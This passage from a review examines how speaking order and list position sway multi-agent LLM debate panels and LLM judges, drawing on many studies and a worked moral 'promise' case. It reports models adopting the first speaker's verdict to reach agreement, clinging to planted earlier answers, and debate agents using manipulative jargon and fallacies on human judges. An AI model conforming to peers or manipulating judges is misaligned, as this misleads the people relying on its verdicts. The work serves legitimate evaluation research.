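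When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Gemini second and Claude third, the panel reached "not at fault" in over 70% of cases. To judge how much GPT-4.1 influenced that result, we need to know each model's verdicts outside the debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each model alone on all 1,000 cases three times. The table gives the averages, along with each model's opening verdicts in synchronous debate, which were also made without seeing the other models' verdicts.

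| Model | Setting | Not at fault | At fault | Both | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | alone | 76% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | synchronous opening | 82% | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | alone | 52% | 15% | 18% | 15% |
| Claude | synchronous opening | 56% | 13% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini | alone | 27% | 39% | 25% | 10% |
| Gemini | synchronous opening | 51% | 34% | 7% | 6% |

A share of "not at fault" verdicts above 70% is close to GPT-4.1's own rate and well above the other two models' rates. When Claude opened, by contrast, the panel's share was probably between about 45% and 65%, because Claude opens with that verdict in roughly 55% of cases and only about a tenth of the debates went past the first round.

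Gemini returned "not at fault" almost twice as often under the debate instructions as it did alone, even before any other agent had responded. Its solo verdicts are therefore a poor baseline for measuring the influence of other agents, because much of the difference between its solo and debate verdicts comes from the instructions.

The shift towards "not at fault" disappeared when GPT-4.1 still spoke first but Claude spoke second and Gemini third. The estimates suggest this is because Gemini often adopts GPT-4.1's verdict when it speaks second, whereas Claude judges more or less independently. If Gemini speaks second, Claude therefore often responds to two matching verdicts. If Claude speaks second and disagrees with GPT-4.1, Gemini responds to one verdict on each side, so the two conformity effects cancel out and Gemini follows its own preference.

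The opening speaker lost one of the published debates, in which Gemini spoke first, Claude second and GPT-4.1 third. The debate was about a British man who refused to spend his house savings on a trip to Disneyland in Florida. His girlfriend called his refusal a dealbreaker. Gemini judged him "not at fault" because it thought she was being unreasonable. Claude thought nobody was at fault because the two wanted different things. GPT-4.1 wrote that it agreed with Claude and gave the same verdict. Gemini kept its verdict in the second round, changed to "both at fault" in the third, and agreed with the others in the fourth.

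After hearing two conflicting verdicts, GPT-4.1 sided with the more recent one. A single debate proves little, but across the three-way debates GPT-4.1 also revised its verdict significantly more often when it spoke right after Claude. The statistical model can't represent this pattern because it counts earlier verdicts but ignores who gave them and how recently.

### Do the reasons move as well?

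An agent might copy a verdict while keeping its own view of what matters in the case. To check for this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label each statement with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or child welfare. They then measured the overlap between two statements by dividing the number of values they shared by the number that appeared in either.

In synchronous debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that began in disagreement and ended in consensus, this overlap rose from 0.35 to 0.45, compared with a rise from 0.29 to 0.30 in debates that never reached consensus. The round-robin debates showed a broadly similar pattern. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's concern with personal liberty when they changed their verdicts, while GPT-4.1 most often took up empathy.

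So the agents' reasons changed along with their verdicts, but this doesn't establish that the reasons persuaded them. An agent that adopted a verdict only to agree would still have to explain it, and the easiest source would be the statement it had just read.

### Different instructions

Removing the passage about goals, including the instruction to put the correct verdict ahead of consensus, did not change how often the agents revised their verdicts. When the researchers instead told the agents to weigh consensus and correctness equally, all three models revised more often. GPT-4.1 showed the largest increase but still revised much less often than the other two.

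| Pair | No consensus, standard instructions | No consensus, equal weight | No consensus, told to convince the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

Claude and Gemini ended in disagreement slightly more often under the equal-weight instructions, even though both had become more willing to change their verdicts. Changing verdicts leads to consensus only if the agents move towards the same one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, revised its verdict in 45% of synchronous debates, the highest rate of any model, but still failed to reach consensus in 28% to 31% of them.

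All of these tests used synchronous debate, so they didn't measure whether different instructions would make GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the first speaker, which is what a panel designer would most want tested.

### Would newer models do the same?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so for any single case we can't tell whether a different verdict came from the change in order or from randomness. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), a separate study of solo verdicts on cases from the same forum, models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases on a simple rerun. Over 1,000 cases, such differences mostly average out and could not plausibly produce a gap between 90% and 40%.

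The wording of the instructions is a further concern. In the same study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions elsewhere in the prompt. Verdicts under these arrangements agreed only 67.6% of the time. The line that tells each round-robin agent its place in the order probably affects verdicts less than asking for the explanation first, but nobody has measured its effect separately.

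The models are the bigger limitation, because all three are well out of date and none used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. No one seems to have directly replicated the work on newer models.

The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), which tested how models respond to peer pressure on moral dilemmas. Its example question, whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others, is close to the promise case. An agent first answered on a seven-point scale. Three copies of the same model then argued for positions the researchers had assigned, and the first agent answered again.

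When two of its three peers disagreed with it, each of the five more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, became more confident in its original answer on average. When all three disagreed, GPT-5.4's probability for its original answer fell by 0.38 and Qwen-3.7-Max's fell by 0.13, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by 0.22. Two less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, steadily lost confidence as more peers disagreed.

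This suggests that if the contractualist in the promise case has already committed to an answer, a split between the consequentialist and the Kantian is unlikely to change it. But in Wang and Koch's experiment, the agent always answered before it heard anyone else. GPT-4.1 was most compliant when it had not yet answered, and the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would behave differently in that position.

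Reversing the speaking order made no significant difference to agents' confidence or to how often they reached consensus in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The study gave agents detailed personas, including age, nationality and political ideology, and had them judge 131 contested Reddit dilemmas independently. It then paired agents who disagreed and had them argue in alternating turns. Reversing the order could still have changed which side they agreed on, which matters most for a verdict.

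*Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) measured which side won in simulated two-sided debates. The agent that spoke first won significantly more than half the time, whichever side it argued. Together, these results make it likely that newer models still have some first-speaker effect, but the very large effect in GPT-4.1 is poor evidence of the effect's size in its successors.

### Political debates in all six orders

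The moral debates above stopped at the first agreement. Those in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) ran much longer. A Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and then gave closing statements. The two partisans tried to influence the neutral agent, which was instructed to listen to both sides. All three agents used Meta's Llama 3.2, and another model scored the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7.

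The researchers tried all six speaking orders and found that order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion (*p* = 0.00017), climate change (*p* = 0.000035) and gun violence (*p* = 0.010). They did not report a significant effect for illegal immigration, the fourth topic. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if order made no difference, so these values are good evidence that an effect exists but don't measure its size.

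Early in the debates, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

This suggests that a longer debate can reduce the first speaker's influence, and that a panel should perhaps keep debating after its members first agree. But good arguments may have contributed little to the convergence. Across the study's other experiments, Republican agents tended to drift towards Democratic positions, so the model's own bias may have led every debate to a similar conclusion. More discussion also doesn't always help. On factual questions, Xu and colleagues found a strong first-speaker effect even after four full rounds.

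Bandaru and colleagues addressed the problem in their main experiments by having the neutral agent speak first. A moral panel has no obvious neutral agent. The contractualist is undecided between "permissible" and "wrong" in the promise case, but it still has its own theory, and opening with what people could reasonably reject would favour that theory's way of describing the case.

### Simultaneous opening statements

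The simplest remedy is to have every agent write its opening before it reads anyone else's. Synchronous debate works this way, and Kaesberg included a version called collective refinement. A designer could also have the agents give their openings simultaneously and then take turns, much as Liu and colleagues did.

Simultaneous openings eliminate the first-speaker effect in the first round because no agent sees another's verdict before giving its own. They also reveal more disagreement. Claude and GPT-4.1 gave different opening verdicts in 34% of the synchronous debates, while only about 10% of the round-robin debates that Claude opened showed a disagreement. Moral questions have no answer key against which to check a consensus, so knowing that the agents initially disagreed is valuable in itself.

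The drawback of synchronous debate is that influence passes from the first speaker to the most stubborn agent. In the synchronous debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, 290 cases began in disagreement and ended in consensus. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so its opening verdict prevailed in at least 284 of those 290. Against Claude, the same reasoning gives at least 214 out of 245. The final verdicts in both sets of debates were much like GPT-4.1's own, and changing the speaking order could not have prevented this because the agents answered at the same time.

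Part of the stubborn agents' resistance seems to come from having an earlier answer on record rather than from having better reasons. In another experiment, Wang and Koch told models that they had previously given an answer they had not actually preferred. GPT-4o then favoured the planted answer about 90% of the time, while newer models did so between 12% and 42% of the time. When models that had accepted a planted answer were given a direct argument for their real preference, GPT-5.4 still kept the planted answer in 27% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47%.

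*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a study of simulated jury deliberation, argues that a panel only appears to deliberate if its jurors rarely revise their first impressions. The paper recommends checking how closely final votes match first votes. A near-perfect match would mean that counting the first votes would have given almost the same result without any discussion.

A low match doesn't prove that the discussion was useful either. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer factual questions, then asked each copy to reconsider without showing it the others' answers. On questions where the copies had disagreed, only 63% of the answers stayed the same. Some of Claude's frequent revisions in the moral debates may also be changes it would have made without seeing the other models' answers, and a panel designer could test for this by running the same check.

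Simultaneous openings still look like the better default for the promise panel. Without them, the contractualist may adopt the first verdict it reads, and we won't know what verdict it would have reached on its own. The risk that agents won't revise their opening verdicts might be smaller on a panel made of copies of one model than between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, although a Kantian told to allow no exceptions will probably change its verdict less readily than a contractualist told to weigh complaints.

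A designer could also record each agent's independent verdict but leave it out of the text that the agent reads during the discussion. The designer would then have a baseline for measuring influence, and the agents would have no earlier answer to defend. But the agents might go back to following whoever speaks first, so the designer would need to test this version separately in several speaking orders.

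## When the last speaker has the advantage

An agent can speak last, after hearing everyone else, or its statement can appear last in the text that another agent or a judge reads. In a round-robin debate, the same agent is usually last in both senses. In a synchronous debate, the agents speak simultaneously, so none speaks first or last, but one statement still appears last in the text.

No other agent can reply to the one that speaks last. Suppose the Kantian closes the promise debate by saying that anyone could excuse a broken promise by pointing to a greater need. The consequentialist then has no turn left to reply that a badly hurt wrist is an unusual kind of need.

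The last speaker can also adapt to what the others have said. If the Kantian has complained about the wasted van and the consequentialist has insisted on the stranger's pain, the contractualist can suggest that breaking the promise was permissible provided she pays for the van. An opening speaker would have to guess that this compromise might work.

Standing last in the text takes no skill. The reader may simply give more weight to whatever it has just read.

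### Independent answers in a list

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of position in the text separately from the effect of speaking late. Ten copies of a model each solved a problem independently, then read the others' solutions in a list and gave an updated answer. The copies wrote their initial solutions before seeing any others, so no solution in the list could rebut or adapt to another.

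The researchers used the answer key to move the agents with correct solutions to the end of the list. They then compared the panel's accuracy with its accuracy under the usual order, which does not depend on who is right.

| Model | Logic puzzles, usual order | Logic puzzles, correct last | Shape puzzles, usual order | Shape puzzles, correct last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2% | 64.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% |
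| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 81.8% | 64.8% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0% | 89.6% | 65.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 90.4% | 72.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 94.0% | 94.0% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the gains across nine models were smaller, from nothing to 6.6 points.

Wrong answers also benefited from being at the end of the list. For each of three logic puzzles, the researchers collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions and had Qwen2.5-7B answer after reading all 80. Each figure below comes from 50 runs.

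| Puzzle | Accuracy, incorrect solutions last | Accuracy, correct solutions last | Accuracy, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of cars | 0% | 94% | 56% |
| Prices of fruit | 4% | 100% | 44% |
| Order of books | 2% | 78% | 14% |

In the first puzzle, rearranging the same 80 solutions produced an order swing of 94 percentage points. Majority pressure can't explain this, because the two sides were equal in number. Position could even outweigh a large majority. When ten incorrect solutions followed 40 correct ones, accuracy fell to about 50% on the first two puzzles and 20% on the third.

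A three-agent panel produces a much shorter text. In the closest comparison, the model was given one correct solution followed by one incorrect solution, and it then answered the three puzzles correctly 6%, 78% and 4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for the same pairs in reverse order, so some of the low scores may have occurred because the wrong answer was tempting, not because it came last.

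These results look like the opposite of the first-speaker effect that Xu and colleagues found with one strong agent and two weak ones. This may be because agents that have not yet answered in a round-robin debate can adopt the opening statement, so that the most recent text also agrees with the first speaker. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the solution at the top of the list had no influence on the ones below it. The wording of the prompt is an unlikely explanation, since both teams described the other agents' answers as "additional advice".

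Outside a test, nobody knows which answers are correct. The paper therefore suggests that the agent whose answer agrees most with the others' should speak last. This usually raised accuracy by less than five points. On a moral panel, it would give the advantage of speaking last to an agent whose verdict was already the most popular.

### Proposals that later speakers can adapt

The advantage of hearing others first is easier to see in a negotiation. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents with different tastes and goals planned a trip. On its turn, an agent could look up information, question another agent or propose an itinerary. The other two voted on each proposal, and an accepted itinerary replaced the current one. The meeting ended when all three agents in a row said they were satisfied, or when they ran out of turns.

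Kikuta used 50 meetings in which the agents' preferences aligned, 50 in which they partly overlapped, and 50 in which at least one agent had to compromise. Kikuta ran each meeting three times, with every agent taking each of the three seats once, so an unusually persuasive agent could not make one seat look better than another.

In both settings with some conflict, the second and third speakers' proposals had significantly higher acceptance rates than the first speaker's. When preferences aligned, the rates did not differ significantly.

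Kikuta's explanation is that the first speaker has to guess what the others will accept, while later speakers can learn from earlier proposals and votes. The agents' behaviour fits this. Most of the first speaker's accepted proposals came after it had asked the others for their views, whereas later speakers often succeeded without asking. If the agents had simply favoured recent proposals, later speakers would probably have done better in the aligned meetings too, unless the acceptance rate there was already too high to rise much.

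So the advantage seems to belong to anyone who has heard the others, including the second speaker. Counting accepted proposals may overstate how much later speakers influence the final plan. In one meeting from a related experiment, the group rejected Noah's proposal twice before Leila proposed an itinerary that included what he wanted. Only Leila's proposal would count as accepted, although Noah's failed attempts shaped the result.

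A late speaker on a moral panel can offer the others a compromise only if the panel can adopt a qualified verdict, such as "permissible if she pays for the van". If the only options are "permissible" and "wrong", the speaker can still tailor its argument to the others.

### Judges and the closing side

When a judge decides, the last speaker addresses a reader who has not committed to either side. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) gave GPT-3.5 transcripts of written debates between people on debate.org, where audience votes determined the winner. They selected 1,300 debates so that the closing side had won exactly half of them.

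GPT-3.5 chose the side that spoke last about 64% of the time when the researchers labelled the two sides A and B. The side arguing for the motion won 61% of the debates it closed and 33% of those it opened. GPT-4 also tended to favour the closing side.

The original audiences may have had the same tendency. In a larger set of debates from the site, audiences chose the closing side as the winner 67.5% of the time, though that could also happen if stronger debaters tended to go second. The sample of 1,300 avoids this problem to the extent that audience votes measure debating quality, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 responded to the closing side's unanswered arguments or to their position at the end of the transcript.

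Both models are long out of date, and later tests of speaking order have produced mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where the debaters wrote simultaneously, three judge models with downloadable weights favoured the argument they read first. The table shows the judges' accuracy under one set of instructions.

| Judge | Before the debate | Correct argument first | Correct argument second |
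|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

Reading the debate helped all three judges in one order and harmed them in the other. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 finding that judges favoured the second speaker in sequential debates, and concludes that the direction of the bias depends on the format and the judge. The format could matter because the second speaker can read and answer the first speaker's argument in a sequential debate, but not in a simultaneous one.

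The size of the effect also depends on the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid-19 and climate change, speaking order affected GPT-4o's judgments more than those of Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

Speaking order had little effect in *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), in which GPT-4o agents argue over whether a news item is real or fake. The researchers reran the debates on 100 fake and 100 real items with the other side speaking first. The verdict changed for seven of the fake items and five of the real ones. Even if all 12 changes had gone in the same direction, the share of items judged real would have moved by only six percentage points.

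Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with order, because the agents' statements were partly random and the researchers did not report a rerun with the same order for comparison. The stakes also differed from those in a contested moral case. A news item with strong evidence on one side leaves less room for speaking order to matter.

### Human judges and four detective stories

People favoured the first speaker in an experiment with 369 participants. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. Each side described the events, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The two sides alternated, so the second speaker always had the last word.

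The study was designed mainly to test manipulative styles of argument, such as needless jargon and logical fallacies, which shifted people's choices by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In debates without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%, although only 72 people judged those debates.

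The experiment used only four stories, however, and each story always had the same side speak first. The true side went first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace, and second in the ones about a stolen briefcase and a stolen trophy. The researchers describe the order as balanced, which is true across the four stories but not within any one of them.

Among participants who explained their choices, accuracy differed greatly between stories.

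| Story | Side telling the truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | first | 72% |
| Necklace | first | 66% |
| Trophy | second | 51% |
| Briefcase | second | 29% |

The briefcase story may just be hard. The thief is one of the porters on a train. The solution rules out an elegant porter partly because he forgot a passenger's name, which a master criminal supposedly would not do. A sensible reader could reject that reasoning whichever side spoke first.

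Even if speaking order had no effect and the stories differed only in difficulty, there would be a one-in-six chance that random assignment put the two easiest stories in the group where the true side speaks first. The reported *p*-value of less than 0.001 does not allow for this, because it treats the participants as independent evidence about order when order was assigned only four times, once per story. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of difficulty.

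Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the same four unmanipulated debates. They chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 judgments, while 71% of people chose the first. The models' split could easily be due to chance, but they did not share people's strong preference for the first speaker. This makes it less likely that the first speakers had better arguments, though people and models may find different arguments convincing.

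A real first-speaker effect among the human judges is plausible because they had not read the story and first learned about the suspects and events from the opening speaker. The second speaker had the final rebuttal but had to change the impression the first had already made.

### How the verdict rule changes the best place

The experiments differed in their tasks as well as their rules, so the comparison below is partly inference. Entries marked "follows from the rule" need no experiment.

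| How the panel reaches its verdict | Place that tends to help | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents speak in turn, then count final statements | first | measured on factual questions |
| Agents speak in turn and stop at the first agreement | first, if later agents conform | measured on moral cases |
| Agents answer independently, read a list and revise | end of the list | measured on puzzles; inference for moral cases |
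| Agents vote on proposals they can revise | second or later, if preferences conflict | measured on travel plans |
| The last agent to join a consensus writes the answer | last, for the wording | follows from the rule |
| The first agent's answer stands if there is no winner | first | follows from the rule |
| A judge reads the debate | depends on the judge and format | measured, with conflicting results |

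The advantage seems to depend mostly on when the deciding participant settles on an answer. An early statement is powerful if undecided agents adopt it and stick to it. Speaking late is more effective if the decision comes after everyone has spoken, or if earlier objections have shown what the others will accept. This is an inference from separate experiments, because no single study has compared all these rules on the same cases.

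In the promise case, if the other two never change their verdicts, the contractualist decides the count of final statements. Speaking after its final statement cannot change the result, so the valuable places are before it. If the contractualist speaks last, which of the other two has the advantage depends on whether it gives more weight to the first argument or the most recent one.

If a judge replaces the count, the final speaker can influence the decision directly. The contractualist might then gain from going last, because it could answer both opponents when neither could reply. But the judge might just as easily have accepted the opening speaker's description of the case by then.

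The advantage of each speaking position also depends on the agents' tasks. Agents that must each apply a different moral theory have less reason to follow an early answer than agents looking for the same fact, so speaking first may help them less. Their aims conflict, like those of the agents in the difficult travel meetings, so hearing the others' objections before speaking may help them more.

### Equal closing turns and reversed replies

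Bandaru and colleagues had a neutral agent speak first in their main political debates, so neither party opened, but the Democrat still spoke last. A last-word effect could therefore have contributed to the Republican agents' drift towards Democratic positions, and a fixed order can't separate that effect from the model's own bias.

One remedy is to have every agent write a closing statement after reading the same transcript, without seeing the others' closings. Each agent can then answer all the earlier arguments but not another agent's closing. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) uses a similar design for questions on which people disagree. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides for three rounds, then write their conclusions after reading the full transcript. A third copy reads the two sides in both orders, and the researchers average its scores.

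*Debate-to-Detect* also has separate closing statements, along with a neutral summary and five judges who each score one aspect of the debate. Its verdicts changed little when the speaking order changed, but Han and colleagues did not repeat that test without the closing statements, so the closings may not be the reason.

Even when agents write their closing statements simultaneously, the transcript must list them in some order. Each agent therefore reads one statement last, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this statement may get extra weight. Randomizing the order prevents the same agent from benefiting every time, but it does not remove any advantage within a single debate. On the promise panel, the designer could show the contractualist the Kantian's statement last in half of the runs and the consequentialist's last in the other half, then check whether the contractualist's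 verdict changes.

Agents that speak in turn can also reply in reverse order. If the first round runs consequentialist, Kantian, contractualist, the second runs contractualist, Kantian, consequentialist. This gives each agent the same average place, but the consequentialist both opens and closes the debate, so reversing the order doesn't help if speaking first and speaking last are the advantages.

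Rotating the order over three rounds avoids giving both ends to one agent:

| Round | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | consequentialist | Kantian | contractualist |
| 2 | Kantian | contractualist | consequentialist |
| 3 | contractualist | consequentialist | Kantian |

Every agent speaks once in each place, but the consequentialist still opens the whole debate and the Kantian still closes it. Balancing this requires separate runs in which different agents open and close. Three runs are enough to give each agent each seat, as in Kikuta's meetings.

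Shuffling a finished debate before a judge reads it is a poor substitute for these runs, because a rebuttal makes little sense before the argument it rebuts. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) compared models' rankings of argument strength with those from a formal method that scores arguments based on which ones support or attack each other. Given worked examples, Llama 3 70B achieved a rank correlation of 0.35 on arguments from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* in their original order. Changing the order while keeping the same relations of support and attack reduced the correlation to 0.17. Closing statements that the agents wrote independently are easier to rearrange, since none replies to another.

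## Position bias in models that judge two answers

A judge model is easier to test for order effects when it compares two finished answers than when it reads a whole debate. In pairwise judging, the model reads a question and two answers, then says which is better or declares a tie. In a swap test, the experimenter shows the model the same pair in reverse order and compares the two verdicts.

Suppose the judge in the promise case reads the consequentialist's statement, then the Kantian's, and chooses the consequentialist's. If it still chooses the consequentialist's after the swap, position did not decide the result. If it now chooses the Kantian's, it has picked the first statement both times, and the panel's verdict depends on the order in which the designer listed them.

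The measure goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then ran the swap test on three judges.

| Judge | Consistent after the swap | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
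| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Some of this bias came from the labels. The prompt called the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When the researchers changed these labels, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 11% of cases, down from 75%, and the second in 29%, up from zero. Panel designers should therefore check whether a label such as "Agent 1" gives an agent an advantage.

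### Separating preference from bias

A simple model separates what the judge thinks of the answers from the effect of their position. Let *d* be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and *b* its bias towards whichever answer comes first, both in log-odds. Then

log-odds of choosing A when A is first = *d* + *b*

log-odds of choosing A when A is second = *d* − *b*

A positive *b* favours the first answer and a negative *b* favours the second. If we test only one order, we see only the sum of preference and bias, so we can't tell them apart. Testing both orders lets us calculate *d* as half the sum of the two log-odds and *b* as half their difference.

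Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it is first and 40% when it is second. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so *d* is about 0.49 and *b* is about 0.90. Setting the bias to zero leaves log-odds of 0.49, or a win rate of 62%. The judge slightly prefers A, but testing only with A first would suggest a strong preference for A, and testing only with A second would suggest a preference for B.

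Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, built a version of this model into a method for combining judgments from people and language models. They tested it on pairs of news article summaries, with three judges at temperature zero. Their bias parameter is half of *b*, so the table doubles it. The last column shows what each estimate implies for two equally good summaries when the judge does not declare a tie.

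| Judge | *b* | Chance of choosing the later of two equal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.14 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% |

DeepSeek's bias was close to zero, and the estimate was consistent with no bias. Haiku's verdicts changed with the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the later summary both times in 794 of these and the earlier summary both times in only one.

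### Other recent measurements

Claude Haiku 4.5 looked much less biased in a larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with the answers in both orders. The study measured how far one position's share of wins was from one half, so a judge that split 60–40 between the positions would score 0.10.

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
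| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

The two results for Haiku may differ because of the task or the prompt. Zhang, Meng and colleagues told their judges to output a single letter, so the judges could not compare the summaries in writing before choosing. The summaries may also have been harder to tell apart than the MT-Bench answers.

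The direction of the bias can differ between studies and prompts. GPT-4o mini favoured the later summary in *BayesJudge*, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the same model preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In the MT-Bench experiments, adding three worked examples to the prompt switched GPT-3.5 from mostly favouring the first answer to mostly favouring the second. So a designer can't assume that a judge's published bias will apply to moral arguments.

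Newer or larger models are less biased on average, but GPT-5.4 was more biased than its smaller version. Rerunning the judge with the answers in the same order doesn't help, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most biased judges in the study by Norman and colleagues, yet they almost always repeated their verdicts when asked again.

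Average bias can also hide inconsistency. If a judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, these biases cancel out in the average, but the order still decides individual cases. Studies that count how often verdicts change when the answers are swapped therefore report larger numbers. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. On average, 31% of their judgments failed the swap test, and even the best judge failed on 24%.

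*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test suite that needs no human answer key because it checks only whether a judge is consistent. On a sample of 1,120 answer pairs, reversing the order of the two answers gave an inconsistent result 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A change from "A is better" to a tie counted as inconsistent.

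These rates include random variation as well as position bias. If order had no effect, two independent verdicts would differ at most two-thirds of the time, which would happen if all three possible verdicts were equally likely. Llama's 76% is above that limit, so at least some of its inconsistency must come from the order. The other two rates are too low to show this.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports the most optimistic recent result. Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, each compared 50 pairs of identical answers. Each judge preferred the first and second answers at rates within four percentage points of each other. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible.

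Identical answers are a weak test, however, because a judge can detect that the texts match and declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues found that the 2023 judges also always declared a tie between identical answers, but were strongly biased when the answers were merely similar. A panel designer needs to know what happens when two different arguments are about equally convincing.

### Why close contests are the most exposed

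In the simple model, the bias changes the log-odds by the same amount in every contest, so it changes the win rate most when the contest is close. The table uses *b* = 0.90, as in the worked example.

| A's win rate without bias | A first | A second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 42 points |
| 62% | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 80% | 91% | 62% | 29 points |
| 95% | 98% | 89% | 9 points |
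| 99% | 99.6% | 98% | 2 points |

If a judge always gives its most probable verdict, as it does at a temperature of zero, the order changes its choice only when *d* is smaller than *b* in absolute value. Here, that means contests that A would win between 29% and 71% of the time without bias.

GPT-4 was less consistent when the two answers were closer in quality. It was consistent on 98.8% of MT-Bench questions when it compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which was closer in quality.

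Feng and colleagues tested this with 650 questions and two sets of answers. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were similar in quality.

| Judge | Inconsistent, easy set | Inconsistent, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

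The figures for people come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. A different student judged each order, so we can't tell how much of the inconsistency is position bias and how much is ordinary disagreement between people.

If all the agents on the promise panel are copies of one model, their statements will probably be equally fluent and well organised, so the judge will have few differences in quality to go on, as in the hard set. A contested moral case also has no known answer that would show that one side is mistaken. On MT-Bench, judgments were consistent for 86% of mathematics questions but only 36% of questions on the humanities and social sciences.

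The comparison is limited because two answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash often make much the same points, while the consequentialist and the Kantian reach opposite verdicts. A judge with a firm view on promises could easily choose between them, however well both were written. In that case *d* would be large and the order would matter little, but the verdict would mostly reflect the judge's own moral view. Position bias is most dangerous when the judge is undecided, which may be when the designer most wants to know what the arguments can contribute.

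### The order of criteria and scores

Fixed criteria can make an undecided judge more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16%. They think judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs. Having several agents debate the comparison usually made the judgments less consistent. With Qwen3-4B, inconsistency on the hard set rose from 39% to 65%.

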